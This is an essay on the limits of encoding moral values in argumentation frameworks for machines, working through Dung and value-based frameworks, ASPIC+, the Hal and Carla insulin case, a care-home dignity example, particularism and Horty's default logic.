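# Limits of encoding moral values in argumentation frameworks, and what designers can do about what is left out

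## How arguments and ranked values encode morality

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. Researchers in artificial intelligence have used such frameworks since the 1990s to model reasoning with conflicting information, most prominently in law. Some designers now use them to give machines moral values. They write moral considerations as arguments, mark the conflicts between them, and apply a formal rule to determine which arguments stand. The machine then acts on those arguments, or learns from a reward that a training program derives from them.

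These encodings are appealing partly because people can read them. In *CAVA*, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend argumentation over training a model on examples because an auditor can see which values the designer put in and how they led to a decision. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) propose an encoding for home assistants and social robots, which may have to decide whether to disclose sensitive information or whose needs to put first. But every consideration has to become an argument, an attack or a place in a ranking before the machine can use it. The moral considerations that an encoding leaves out or misstates are its remainder.

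### Arguments, attacks and extensions

The formal theory goes back to Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung ignores the content of arguments and represents only the relations between them. A framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments.

In Dung's own example, two speakers, I and A, come from countries at war and disagree about who is blocking negotiations. I says his government cannot negotiate because A's government does not recognise it (argument i₁). A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either (a). I answers that A's government is a terrorist government (i₂), which is meant to excuse not recognising it. So i₁ and a attack each other, i₂ attacks a, and nothing attacks i₂.

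A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. For example, {i₁, i₂} is conflict-free, but {i₁, a} is not, because a attacks i₁. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks that attacker. Here {i₂} defends i₁, because i₂ attacks a, the only attacker of i₁. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, so someone could hold it as a position and answer every attack on it.

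An extension is a set of arguments that a person can accept together under some stated rule. Two rules matter most here. The grounded extension is the cautious one, and a reader can find it by hand. Write F(S) for all the arguments that a set S defends, start from the empty set, and apply F until nothing changes:

- F(∅) = {i₂}, since the empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers.
- F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}, since i₂ defends i₁.
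- F({i₁, i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}, so the process stops.

The grounded extension is {i₁, i₂}, and A's argument is out. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. The only one here is also {i₁, i₂}.

The two rules give different results if I never makes the terrorism charge, because i₁ and a then simply attack each other. The grounded extension is empty, but there are two preferred extensions, {i₁} and {a}, and nothing in the framework favours either. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, suggests that the right attitude depends on the task. A judge deciding on guilt should accept only what survives on every reading, whereas a software agent with two conflicting goals does better to pick one and achieve it. A machine facing a moral dilemma is often in the agent's position, since doing nothing is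 also a choice, but ideally it would have a reason for choosing one option over the other.

In the example, I wins because nobody entered a reply to i₂. The charge of terrorism may be false or beside the point, but an objection has no effect unless someone enters it. Anyone who encodes morality this way is therefore relying on the list of arguments being good enough.

### Values and audiences

Bench-Capon introduced values into these frameworks in 2002 in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, which starts with a disagreement about income tax. One person wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other wants to leave it alone to reward enterprise. Their arguments conflict, but neither person has any reason to withdraw their argument, and each may grant that the other has a point. They differ in how they rank equality and enterprise. Dung's framework cannot represent that difference,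 because in it an attack from an accepted argument always succeeds.

A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) makes room for it with three additions: a set of values, a function val that assigns each argument the one value it promotes, and a set of audiences. An audience is a person or group represented by its ordering of the values. An attack then counts as a defeat only under a condition:

*A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's.*

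An attack succeeds if both arguments promote the same value or if the audience has no preference between their values. Facts need separate treatment, because preferring to travel by train doesn't make trains run during a strike. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, give factual arguments the value Truth and require every audience to rank it first.

Removing the attacks that fail for an audience turns a VAF into a Dung framework, which can then be solved for that audience. The audience's ranking of values also removes most deadlocks. If attacks form a cycle through arguments with at least two different values, then somewhere on the cycle an argument with the lowest-ranked value attacks one with a higher value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. So if every cycle includes at least two values, each audience gets exactly one preferred extension, which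 is non-empty and is also the grounded extension.

That proviso should be questioned more often than it is. In the 2003 journal version of *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon treats a circle of attacks among arguments that share one value as a sure sign of flawed reasoning. This looks too strong for ethics. A rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people has an argument for saving each of them. Both arguments rest on the value of life and each attacks the other, but she has made no mistake in reasoning.

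Bench-Capon classifies arguments by which audiences accept them. An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it is in the extension under every ordering of the values, *subjectively acceptable* if it is in under some orderings, and *indefensible* if it is in under none. Here, "objectively" means only that people who share the same arguments, attacks and value labels will accept the argument however they rank the values.

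### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal theorists Coleman and Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses he runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of hers. Was he justified, and does he owe her anything? The 2003 paper builds up the dispute argument by argument. The first four are:

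- A (life): Hal is justified, since a person may use another's property to save his own life.
- B (property): it is wrong to infringe another's property rights. B attacks A.
- C (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B.
- D (life): nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he were unable to pay, and if he would owe nothing then, he owes nothing now. D attacks C.

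For an audience that ranks life above property, D is accepted because nothing attacks it. D defeats C, which leaves B without a successful attacker, so B is also accepted. B attacks A, but the attack fails because A's value ranks higher. The extension is {A, B, D}, so Hal was justified, infringing property is still wrong, and Hal need not compensate Carla.

If property ranks above life instead, D is still accepted, but its attack on C fails. C then defeats B, so A is accepted. The extension is {A, C, D}, which means Hal was justified but has to pay. A and D are accepted under both rankings, so they are objectively acceptable, while the acceptance of B and C depends on the ranking. Without values, D would defeat C, so B would be accepted and would defeat A.

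The framework has worked well so far, but two more arguments cause problems. E (property) attacks D on the ground that poverty is no defence to theft, and A attacks E. F (life) attacks A on the ground that Hal has put Carla's own life in danger, and C attacks F, because a Carla who has been properly compensated is not in danger. The last addition, G, is the fact that Hal checked and Carla had plenty of insulin, which defeats F.

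| Arguments included | Accepted with life above property | Accepted with property above life |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C |
| A to D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| A to F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| A to G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |

In the row "A to F", Hal's plea (A) survives only for an audience that ranks life below property, even though the plea rests on the value of life. A survives only if C defeats F, and C defeats F only if property outranks life. This result reflects how the arguments attack one another rather than any moral insight, and it disappears once G is added.

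The 2002 paper models the same case differently. The duty to compensate attacks Hal's plea directly, and another argument, based on life, is that no one may save himself by endangering somebody else. Hal's plea is indefensible whether life or property ranks higher, and the conclusion is that he may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. In the first version in the table, which has the same author and the same two values, every audience must accept the plea. Changing which arguments attack which therefore affected the result more than reversing the ranking of life and property did.

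### Looking inside an argument

Dung's framework and the VAF both treat an argument as a point connected to others by arrows, without representing its internal structure. ASPIC+, a widely used framework, builds arguments from premises and inference rules, then evaluates them using Dung's rules. Its premises are either axioms, which cannot be challenged, or ordinary premises, which can. Its inference rules are either strict, meaning that true premises guarantee the conclusion, or defeasible, meaning that the premises only create a presumption in its favor.

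Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, explain the kinds of attack with a small detective story. We believe John was in Holland Park this morning, and since Holland Park is in London, it follows strictly that he was in London. Jan, however, reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time. An attack can take three forms:

- *Undermining* hits an ordinary premise. If our belief about Holland Park is a bare premise, Jan's report undermines it.
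- *Rebutting* hits the conclusion of a defeasible step. If we inferred that John was in the park from having seen him there, Jan's report rebuts that conclusion.
- *Undercutting* hits the step from reason to conclusion. We learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend. This does not show that John was in London. It shows that Jan's word, in this instance, is no good reason to think he was in Amsterdam.

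Preferences affect some attacks here too. An undermining or rebutting attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than the specific part of the argument it targets, while an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of preferences. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues build their moral arguments in this format, with each argument typically representing one person's reason for or against an action, based on a single value. They recommend entering the facts as axioms, so that only the moral reasons can be disputed.

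### Can all moral values go in?

Rémy Chaput, who works on teaching machines ethical behaviour, gave a short talk titled *Using argumentation to design reward functions* at The Value Connection workshop on 16 March 2023. He argued that argument graphs are easier than mathematical formulas to discuss with lawyers, philosophers and users (Chaput, 2023). His last slide listed open questions, including "Can all moral values be implemented using argumentation frameworks?" Beneath it he wrote "Probably not" and asked how to mitigate this.

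The slide gives no reason for this, and the reason matters because people mean at least four things when they say that a value resists formalisation. It may be impossible to express in the chosen formalism. It may be possible to express only case by case, once the verdict is known. It may be expressible but take too much work to write down or too much computation to use. Or it may be easy to express and compute, but not the designer's decision to make. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

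Whether a moral consideration can be expressed depends on the formalism. In the tax quarrel, a person who puts equality first and a person who puts enterprise first draw the same graph in Dung's framework, though they disagree about what to do. Bench-Capon solved this problem by adding values. Prakken describes a subtler one. Frameworks that add only a preference between whole arguments cannot record at which point one argument attacks another, so they may apply the preference in the wrong place and accept conclusions that contradict each other. ASPIC+ solves this by representing the internal structure of arguments. These successes are a reason not to give up too early when a consideration does not fit, but they do not show that a formalism can always be extended to fit it. Prakken's introductory example is a dispute over whether newspapers may report a cabinet minister's illness. The answer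 depends on whether privacy outranks public significance *in this case*, given that the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work. A VAF attaches its ranking to the audience and cannot represent a reason why the ranking should differ from one case to the next. Values that nobody can rank raise a further difficulty.

The worry about known verdicts is less familiar but probably more serious in practice. An encoder who already knows the right answer can nearly always draw a graph that yields it. The 2002 paper even offers heuristics for doing so. When a disputant dislikes an argument's status, the heuristics identify where to add a new argument, and for which value, to change it. This is sensible advice for debaters, whose job is to find the next argument. But because a designer can adjust a graph in the same way, its agreement with accepted verdicts is weak evidence that the encoding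 has captured anything.

In Bench-Capon's own variation on the story, Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic, so her life is not in danger. He deletes the argument about endangering her and solves the graph again. With life ranked above property, Hal may now keep the insulin without paying, and the same ranking would seem to permit theft by the starving, at least from people who are not starving themselves. Bench-Capon remarks that we may object to this. He then adds three arguments, about other diabetics who may rely on Carla's stock, whether she is well supplied, and whether Hal could know that, and the duty to compensate becomes objectively acceptable again. The added arguments are plausible, but he added them after getting an unwelcome result, and a machine alone in the pharmacy would have had only the graph its designer gave it. The fair test is to fix the encoding first and then try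 it on new cases.

For a single known audience, an efficient algorithm finds the set of accepted arguments, provided that no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value. Finding what every audience would accept is harder, because n values can be ranked in n! ways. Two values have 2 orderings, five have 120 and ten have 3,628,800. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report in *Value-based Argumentation* that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable (accepted by at least one audience) is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is objectively acceptable (accepted by every audience) is coNP-complete. Shortcuts exist for many graphs, but no known algorithm is fast in every case for either problem, and there probably isn't one. Bench-Capon replies that real disputes usually involve few values, often just two, which seems right for disputes between people.

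The effort of writing out the arguments is likely to become a problem sooner. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a standard form for moral and practical arguments: in these circumstances, do this action, to bring about this situation, which achieves a goal, which promotes a value. They pair it with seventeen critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described, whether another action would promote the same value, and whether a side effect harms a different one. Each question is a possible attack, and each answer is a new argument that may face further attacks. Even McKinlay and colleagues' running example of a garden sprinkler needs two values, a measurable stand-in for each, two options, a preference ranking of each stand-in's states, and another of the values, before accounting for any change in the weather.

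None of this addresses the complaint about standing. The ranking "life above property" is easy to express and enter, takes almost no computation, and applies to cases nobody has thought of yet. But with arguments A to D it also cancels Carla's claim to compensation, and she could fairly ask who decided that. The formalism doesn't answer her, because a VAF can represent every possible ordering of the values but doesn't specify which to use. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that in persuasion the person being persuaded supplies the ordering, whereas in joint deliberation the parties have to find one that all of them can accept. In slides, Chaput likewise recommends that users, regulators and other interested parties discuss the choice of values along with designers.

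A designer who acts only on objectively acceptable arguments does not have to rank the values, but the result still depends on how the graph was built. In the four-argument version, every audience accepts that Hal may take the insulin, and only the compensation is in dispute. That agreement holds only for that graph, for which somebody decided that the argument from poverty promotes life rather than, say, equality, and left out the danger to Carla. If F is added without G, an audience that puts life first no longer accepts Hal's plea.

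## Turning moral concepts into conditions a program can check

In the insulin case, the arguments were already written, and Bench-Capon could see that the argument about endangering Carla no longer held once she was a pharmacist. A machine has to handle this step too. Before a formal rule can determine whether the argument "this violates her dignity" stands, a person or a program must decide whether it applies to the situation.

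Researchers often put off turning moral concepts into conditions a program can check. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 articles and found that the word "value" often appears without a definition, as a placeholder for whoever builds a system to fill in. Most articles that do define it use something like "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Several borrow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten types of value, which include security, benevolence and conformity. A designer can use such a list to label arguments, but not to tell whether a particular act is benevolent.

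Part of the difficulty is finding a formal language that can express moral claims, and this part can be solved. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) first tries to write the claims in a moral dilemma in propositional logic, which treats each whole statement as one symbol. Even a simple version of the dilemma takes nine symbols, and the attempt fails because the logic cannot express enough. In the insulin case, "Hal is diabetic" and "Carla is diabetic" would be two unrelated symbols, with no way to write "anyone who is diabetic". Predicate logic solves this problem because it has names, properties and a way to say "for all". But it lets a designer write *diabetic(x)* and *violates_dignity(x)* equally easily, even though there is a blood test for diabetes and no comparable test for violating dignity.

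The website of SWI-Prolog, a logic programming system, has a program that reduces the insulin case to conditions such as *has*, *need*, *diabetic* and *paid*. Most of these are easy to check. *Paid* is harder because it stands in for the moral notion of compensation. A cheque in the post would satisfy a literal reading of *paid*, but Carla would still have no insulin tonight. The argument that compensation puts her out of danger only works if she gets insulin in time.

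### Dignity in a care home

Suppose a robot helps the residents of a care home to wash and dress. Its designer wants the argument "this violates her dignity" to attack any action that does so, and writes a first condition:

*An action violates a resident's dignity if it lets another person see her undressed without her consent.*

A program can check each part of this condition, at least roughly, with a camera and a record of consents. The program then applies the condition to a resident called Ines.

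| Case | Result of the condition | What most people would probably say |
|---|---|---|
| The robot opens the bathroom door to a visitor while Ines is washing | Violation | Violation |
| Ines collapses in the shower and the robot lets in a paramedic | Violation | No violation |
| The robot announces to the dining room that Ines needs a clean pad | No violation | Violation |
| Ines signed a general consent form on arrival, and the robot now leaves the door open whenever she baths | No violation | Violation |

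The designer can patch all three failures by adding an exception for emergencies, a clause about embarrassing disclosures, and a requirement that consent be specific and freely given. But then "emergency", "embarrassing" and "freely" need conditions of their own. If she defines "embarrassing" as any mention of bodily functions in front of others, the robot can no longer answer when Ines asks it, with her daughter in the room, whether she has taken her laxative. Eventually the designer either settles for a measurable condition and accepts its errors, or keeps the moral term and leaves a person to judge whether it applies.

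A miss is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm adds an argument that shouldn't be there, but another argument may still defeat it. If the robot's audience ranks life above dignity, the paramedic still gets in, though the robot's explanation will wrongly mention a violation. A miss leaves an argument out of the graph, and no ranking can give weight to an argument that isn't there.

*Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) distinguishes a moral value from an "ethical objective", which drives a learning machine towards the best compliance with that value. It does so because some values, such as human dignity, may be unfeasible to specify formally. A designer can still pick out important aspects of such a value, such as that killing someone violates their dignity, and reward or punish the machine accordingly. The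 paper accepts that this may leave some corner cases uncovered.

This is sensible advice when a machine has a narrow job. Chaput and colleagues test their method on a simulated electricity grid, where few of a machine's actions affect anyone's dignity. In the care home, however, nobody would program the robot to commit the clear violations, and the corner cases come up every morning. Even the killing example is disputable, since many supporters of assisted dying appeal to dignity.

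### McDowell's case against codification

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that no draft will be adequate, however often the designer revises it. He rejects the idea that a good person reaches judgements by deduction from a general principle and a fact about the situation. An encoding works in roughly this way.

McDowell's example is kindness. A kind person pays proper attention to other people's feelings, but must also see when the important fact is that someone has a right, not that someone else will be upset. So nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. McDowell extends this to all the virtues, which he regards as one complex sensitivity to what situations require. If he is right, nobody can finish the conditions for one moral concept before working on the others, and giving each argument a single value separates values that depend on one another. A designer can reasonably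 reply that McDowell assumes a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, whereas ordinary speakers say "that was kind, but it wasn't fair". She can encode the ordinary sense and let the ranking of values settle the conflict.

The claim about codification is harder to escape. McDowell writes that however subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically will in some cases seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. She need not have changed her mind, because her view was never one that a formula could capture. He does not offer a proof. He thinks anyone without a prejudice should find it implausible that an adult moral outlook could be codified, and he spends much of the paper on that prejudice, the belief that judging consistently must mean following a rule one could state.

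McDowell argues against it with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. Everything he wrote before fits his rule as well as ours. In McDowell's view, the rest of us agree on how to continue because we share a sense of what is similar to what, and no inner mechanism guarantees that agreement. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement is not defective for depending on it openly, as it does when two people have run out of arguments and one can only say "But don't you see?"

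This is a good defence of judging without a formula, but it does not show that there is no formula. The rule "add 2" has one, and a pocket calculator applies it without sharing anyone's sense of similarity. A designer could accept everything McDowell takes from Wittgenstein and still look for conditions. She should worry more about his prediction that counterexamples will keep coming, which experience mostly supports.

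McDowell considers someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She had several concerns she could have acted on, and in McDowell's view she chose as she did because her friend's trouble stood out to her as the fact that mattered. He denies that anyone could rank such concerns in advance, for example by placing friendship above pleasure, even with a separate ranking for each type of situation. In a value-based framework, much of the work of picking out the fact that matters would have to happen before the ranking applies, when somebody selects the facts that will become arguments.

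### Concepts without a neutral shape

Dignity is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as cruelty and tact do. Philosophers influenced by McDowell make the stronger claim that such concepts are shapeless, an idea that Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* traces to a paper McDowell published in 1981. Most philosophers agree that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. McDowell argues that there may still be no neutral way to group just the cruel acts together, however many of them we list in neutral terms. Similarly, opening the bathroom door on Ines and announcing that she needs a clean pad both violate her dignity, but they have no movement, words or state of dress in common. Anyone who understands dignity sees at once why these acts belong together, but it is hard to say why without using the word "dignity" or a close relative.

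If the shapelessness thesis is true, the designer's list of conditions has no natural end. But Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, evaluative concepts are shapeless, and he replies that, for all we know, they are not. He also argues that if evaluative terms are shapeless, so are many non-evaluative terms. For example, perhaps only psychological terms can capture what all pains have in common, or all beliefs.

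I think this is mixed news for encoders. It suggests that the obstacle is not a special mystery about morality, and that someone who cannot define a concept may still recognise instances of it reliably, as people do with pain. But it also means that better sensors alone won't help, because the designer's difficulty is grouping the facts, not collecting them. Väyrynen also notes that a pattern too complicated to put into words would still be a shape. That matters a good deal in metaethics but very little to a designer who has to write the conditions.

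Even a word with a serviceable definition can leave it unclear whether the word applies in a case nobody foresaw. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this problem in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether it is one, because nobody had any reason to make them settle it. We can close the gaps we foresee, but there will always be others.

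H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argues that the rule-makers had not foreseen the toy car and had also not decided how much peace in the park they would give up for the children's enjoyment. Applying the rule to the toy car therefore requires a new choice, because even a cleverer reading of the rule would not reveal the answer.

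Ines's robot will encounter such cases. For example, a visitor might ask it to generate a realistic video of Ines undressed. Nobody has seen her undressed, so the condition returns no violation. Adding a clause that covers synthetic images takes a minute, but the designer must first recognize what is wrong with the video.

Professional codes of ethics have the same problem. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, observe that codes use terms such as honesty, confidentiality and empathy, whose meaning can shift with context, and that experts can hardly write detailed rules for every situation. They have a program learn the missing rules for customer-service chatbots. A trainer supplies the facts of a case and an ethical evaluation, and the program searches for logical rules that fit. The learned rules have the advantage of being readable. But the program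 can only combine conditions from the vocabulary it starts with, so it would not come up with a condition about synthetic images either.

### If people can learn a concept, is there a pattern?

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) gives the strongest reply to all this. It begins with how neutral information guides moral judgement. We judge an action wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, right when we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. An argumentation framework can easily represent this. Each new fact brings an argument that attacks the one before it, so the third argument restores the first.

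Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out how they get from there to a pattern. People meet only finitely many examples of any concept, yet after seeing enough games, say, they can tell whether something new is a game. They cannot have learned the cases one by one, so they must have picked up something the cases share. The shared property could be having at least one of several features, *F₁ or F₂ or F₃*, and it may be enormously complex. But words apply because of how things are, so if wrong acts had nothing in common at the natural level, it would be incredible that we apply the word "wrong" to them so consistently.

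Tsu, who defends shapelessness, collects four replies:

- Jay Garfield objects that finite minds could only learn a fairly short and clear pattern. If there were one, somebody should have managed to state it by now.
- Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn typical features and not common ones. Her subjects recognised a robin as a bird faster than a penguin.
- John Horty treats competence as a grasp of defaults. We infer that Tweety flies because birds fly, and take it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin.
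- On a view Tsu derives from McDowell, what unites the cases lies in our shared responses. An outsider might watch an elderly man dance in a colourful costume for his aged parents, many times over, and spot what the performances have in common without seeing why they are acts of filial piety.

The first reply seems weak to me. Children learn the grammar of their language from finitely many sentences, yet very few adults could state it. More generally, a competent judge's brain is finite and sorts cases, so in some sense it follows a pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right about that much, but they don't claim that a designer can write the pattern down using conditions a machine can check. The outsider at the dance has a pattern that a machine could check, but it's the wrong pattern.

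Horty's account should suit an encoder best because it doesn't require a definition of dignity. She can enter "being seen undressed without consent violates dignity" as a default and add arguments that undercut it, which these formalisms handle well. But on this account, competence includes knowing when a default fails. The hard part is now listing the exceptions rather than defining dignity, and nothing so far guarantees that the list is finite.

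### A framework that fits every known case

There is a quick argument that none of this matters, because a framework can reproduce any finite set of moral judgements. The argument is correct, and the construction takes a few lines. Record each case as a list of facts together with a judgement, and then:

1. Add a default argument D: "this does not violate dignity".
2. For every case *k* that people judged a violation, add an argument vₖ: "the facts are exactly those of case *k*, so this violates dignity".
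3. Let vₖ enter the graph only when its facts hold, and let it attack D.

Nothing attacks vₖ, so in case *k* the grounded extension is {vₖ}. In every other case it is {D}. The framework therefore matches every recorded judgement, as long as cases with the same recorded facts received the same judgement. If two such cases were judged differently, either the record leaves out a fact that mattered or the judges were inconsistent.

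This is a lookup table drawn as a graph. It gets all four cases from the care home right, but if a plumber appears at the bathroom door instead of a visitor, it returns "no violation" because nobody has judged that case. Just 20 yes-or-no facts produce 1,048,576 possible situations, so 1,000 judged cases cover less than 0.1% of them. Every way of filling in the rest is consistent with the table, including many that would horrify the people who judged the first 1,000. Wittgenstein's pupil was in the same position at 1000, because the numbers he had written so far were consistent with any continuation of the series.

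Tsu illustrates what is missing with jade, a name we give to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They share the property of being *jadeite or nephrite*, but that property is trivial. Similarly, showing that all acts of stealing and killing share the property of being stealing or killing would not support the case for moral principles. The lookup table supplies only a list of instances joined by "or", which we can always write. A list of features joined by "or" would be worth having, because it would apply to instances nobody has met.

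The table also lacks reasons. McDowell's pupils see a few instances, hear something about why that was the thing to do, and then carry on by themselves. The table contains only the instances. Ines's family could not learn from it why the open door was wrong. If they persuaded the designer that one entry was mistaken, correcting it would leave every similar entry unchanged. So when a designer reports that her framework agrees with people's judgements, it makes sense to ask how many arguments she used per judgement.

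Real encodings fall between a table and a principle, and the closer they are to a table, the faster they grow. Dyoub and colleagues report a similar objection from the computer scientist Marek Sergot, who discussed Atkinson and Bench-Capon's treatment of the insulin case in a 2016 presentation. Sergot held that the argumentation representation does not work well or scale. He proposed using conditional instructions instead, ordered by priority and open to exceptions, and implemented them as a logic program.

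Dyoub and colleagues report the verdict without the reasoning behind it, but the case suggests where the difficulty would start. "Hal endangers Carla by taking her insulin" is one argument about two named people. Among ten diabetics, any of whom might take insulin from any other, there are 90 such arguments, not counting replies. A single conditional rule with variables covers them all, and it stops applying when the owner turns out to be a pharmacist, without anyone having to delete it.

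I think this is more an objection to drawing graphs by hand than to argumentation. A program can generate all 90 arguments from one template, and the standard form that Atkinson and Bench-Capon use for practical arguments suits this. Sergot's instructions are shorter to write, but someone still has to define what counts as endangering the owner.

### Asking a language model

A designer who cannot write the condition can use a language model instead. The program gives the model a description of the situation and a question, such as whether the announcement would humiliate Ines, and enters the answer as a premise in the otherwise unchanged framework. The designer needs no formula for "humiliate" because the model learned the word from a vast number of uses rather than from a definition. In that respect it resembles McDowell's pupil more than his rule book. A current model would almost certainly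 classify the announcement in the dining room as humiliating, which the designer's condition failed to do.

Such success does not prove that dignity has a neutral shape. The model learned from text in which people had already used evaluative words, and it usually judges a description that a person wrote. Whoever writes "the robot told the whole dining room" has already noticed what matters. A robot working from its own cameras would have to pick that fact out from the soup, the seating plan and the time of day. Morgan and Wyner prefer logic-based systems partly because language models have trouble with irrelevant information. They had much older models in mind, and models have since become better at ignoring padding. That improvement alone does not remove the worry, because in moral cases deciding which facts are irrelevant is a large part of the judgement.

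To test such a judge, a designer should compare how often the model differs from a person with how often two people differ on the same cases. A single figure for agreement with people is less informative, because the clear cases raise it and people disagree with one another about the hard ones. Misses and false alarms should be counted separately, for the reason given above. The designer should also reword each case without changing the facts. If the model's answer changes, the robot will accept different arguments in the same situation, and the fault will not be visible in the graph.

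The auditor can still read in the graph that the robot kept quiet because speaking would have humiliated Ines, but not how the model reached that conclusion. If she asks the model, the explanation it produces may not describe what led to its answer. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues' advice to enter facts as axioms works badly when a model supplies the premises, because "this would humiliate her" looks like a fact in the graph but is the sort of claim people dispute. Entering it as an ordinary premise would be safer, because Ines could then attack it by saying that she doesn't mind.

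## Context that changes whether a fact is a reason

Ines might tell the robot that she doesn't mind people hearing about the pad. She would be disputing whether the announcement counts against the robot, not whether the robot made it. An encoding can therefore have every fact right and still misjudge the case, because a fact that is a reason in one situation may not be a reason in another.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls this view holism about reasons. The seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) includes his example of a borrowed book. Suppose Nora has borrowed a book from Sam. Normally that is a reason for her to return it to him. But if Sam stole the book from a library, Dancy holds that the loan gives her no reason at all to return it to him, rather than a reason outweighed by a better one to take it to the library.

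The same fact can also be a reason for something in one context and against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, someone has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red to her, that is now a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favour when the act is meant as a protest against a law that meddles in private life.

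### From holism to particularism

Dancy uses holism to argue for particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of general moral principles. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A feature that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or may be a reason against.
2. A moral principle states that some feature always counts in the same direction, or always settles what to do.
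3. So a feature can give us a reason without falling under any moral principle.
4. Sound moral judgement is a matter of responding to the reasons present in the case.
5. So sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of moral principles.

Dancy first supported premise 1 with examples. Since 2000 he has relied more on a general argument, which the handout sets out. Reasons for belief are holistic, as the drug example shows, and so are everyday practical reasons. Aesthetic reasons are too, since a metaphor that works in one poem may be trite in another. He finds it incredible that moral reasons should follow a different logic from the rest.

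His opponents, the generalists, can answer that he has described the reasons incompletely. Nora's full reason was that she had borrowed a book *that Sam rightfully owned*, and whenever that is true, it counts in favour of returning the book. Dancy replies that the loan is the reason and Sam's ownership only enables the loan to be a reason. He adds that if we put every such condition into the reason, it will grow to include nearly the whole situation, and no principle built from it will help anyone decide anything. The handout questions this because it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of Dancy's cases.

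A designer could easily write four conditions, but the number that come to mind is a poor guide to the number that matter. Besides the theft, Sam may have since given Nora the book, asked her to pass it on to his sister, or borrowed it from her in the first place. These four took little effort to find, so there are probably more.

### Reasons as default rules

Premise 2 is easier to attack. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty works out a logic in which all reasons come from general rules, but a given fact is a reason only in some contexts. Its basic unit is a default rule, X → Y, which lets us conclude Y from X unless something interferes. A theory consists of hard facts, a set of defaults and a priority ordering that makes some defaults stronger than others.

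A reasoner has to choose which defaults to rely on, and Horty calls any such choice a scenario. Three definitions determine which scenarios are acceptable:

- A scenario *triggers* a default if the facts, together with the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario, imply the default's premise.
- A scenario *conflicts* with a default if they imply the opposite of its conclusion.
- One default *defeats* another if the scenario triggers it, it is stronger, and its conclusion contradicts the other's.

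A default is binding if the scenario triggers it, the scenario does not conflict with it, and no other default defeats it. A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Horty adds a condition to stop a default such as A → A from supporting itself. Reasons are the premises of triggered defaults.

Under the definitions so far, a defeated default is still triggered, so nothing can make a reason disappear. Horty therefore adds a predicate, Out(δ), meaning that default δ is out of play, and changes the first definition so that a scenario cannot trigger δ if the scenario implies Out(δ). He calls this exclusion, and it plays the same role as undercutting in ASPIC+.

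The borrowed book needs two defaults:

- δ₁: Nora borrowed the book from Sam → she returns it to him.
- δ₂: Sam stole the book → Out(δ₁).

The facts are that she borrowed it and he stole it. Two defaults give four possible scenarios. The two conclusions don't conflict, so here the binding defaults are exactly the triggered ones.

| Scenario | Defaults it triggers | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | δ₁, δ₂ | No |
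| {δ₁} | δ₁, δ₂ | No |
| {δ₂} | δ₂ | Yes |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | δ₂ | No |

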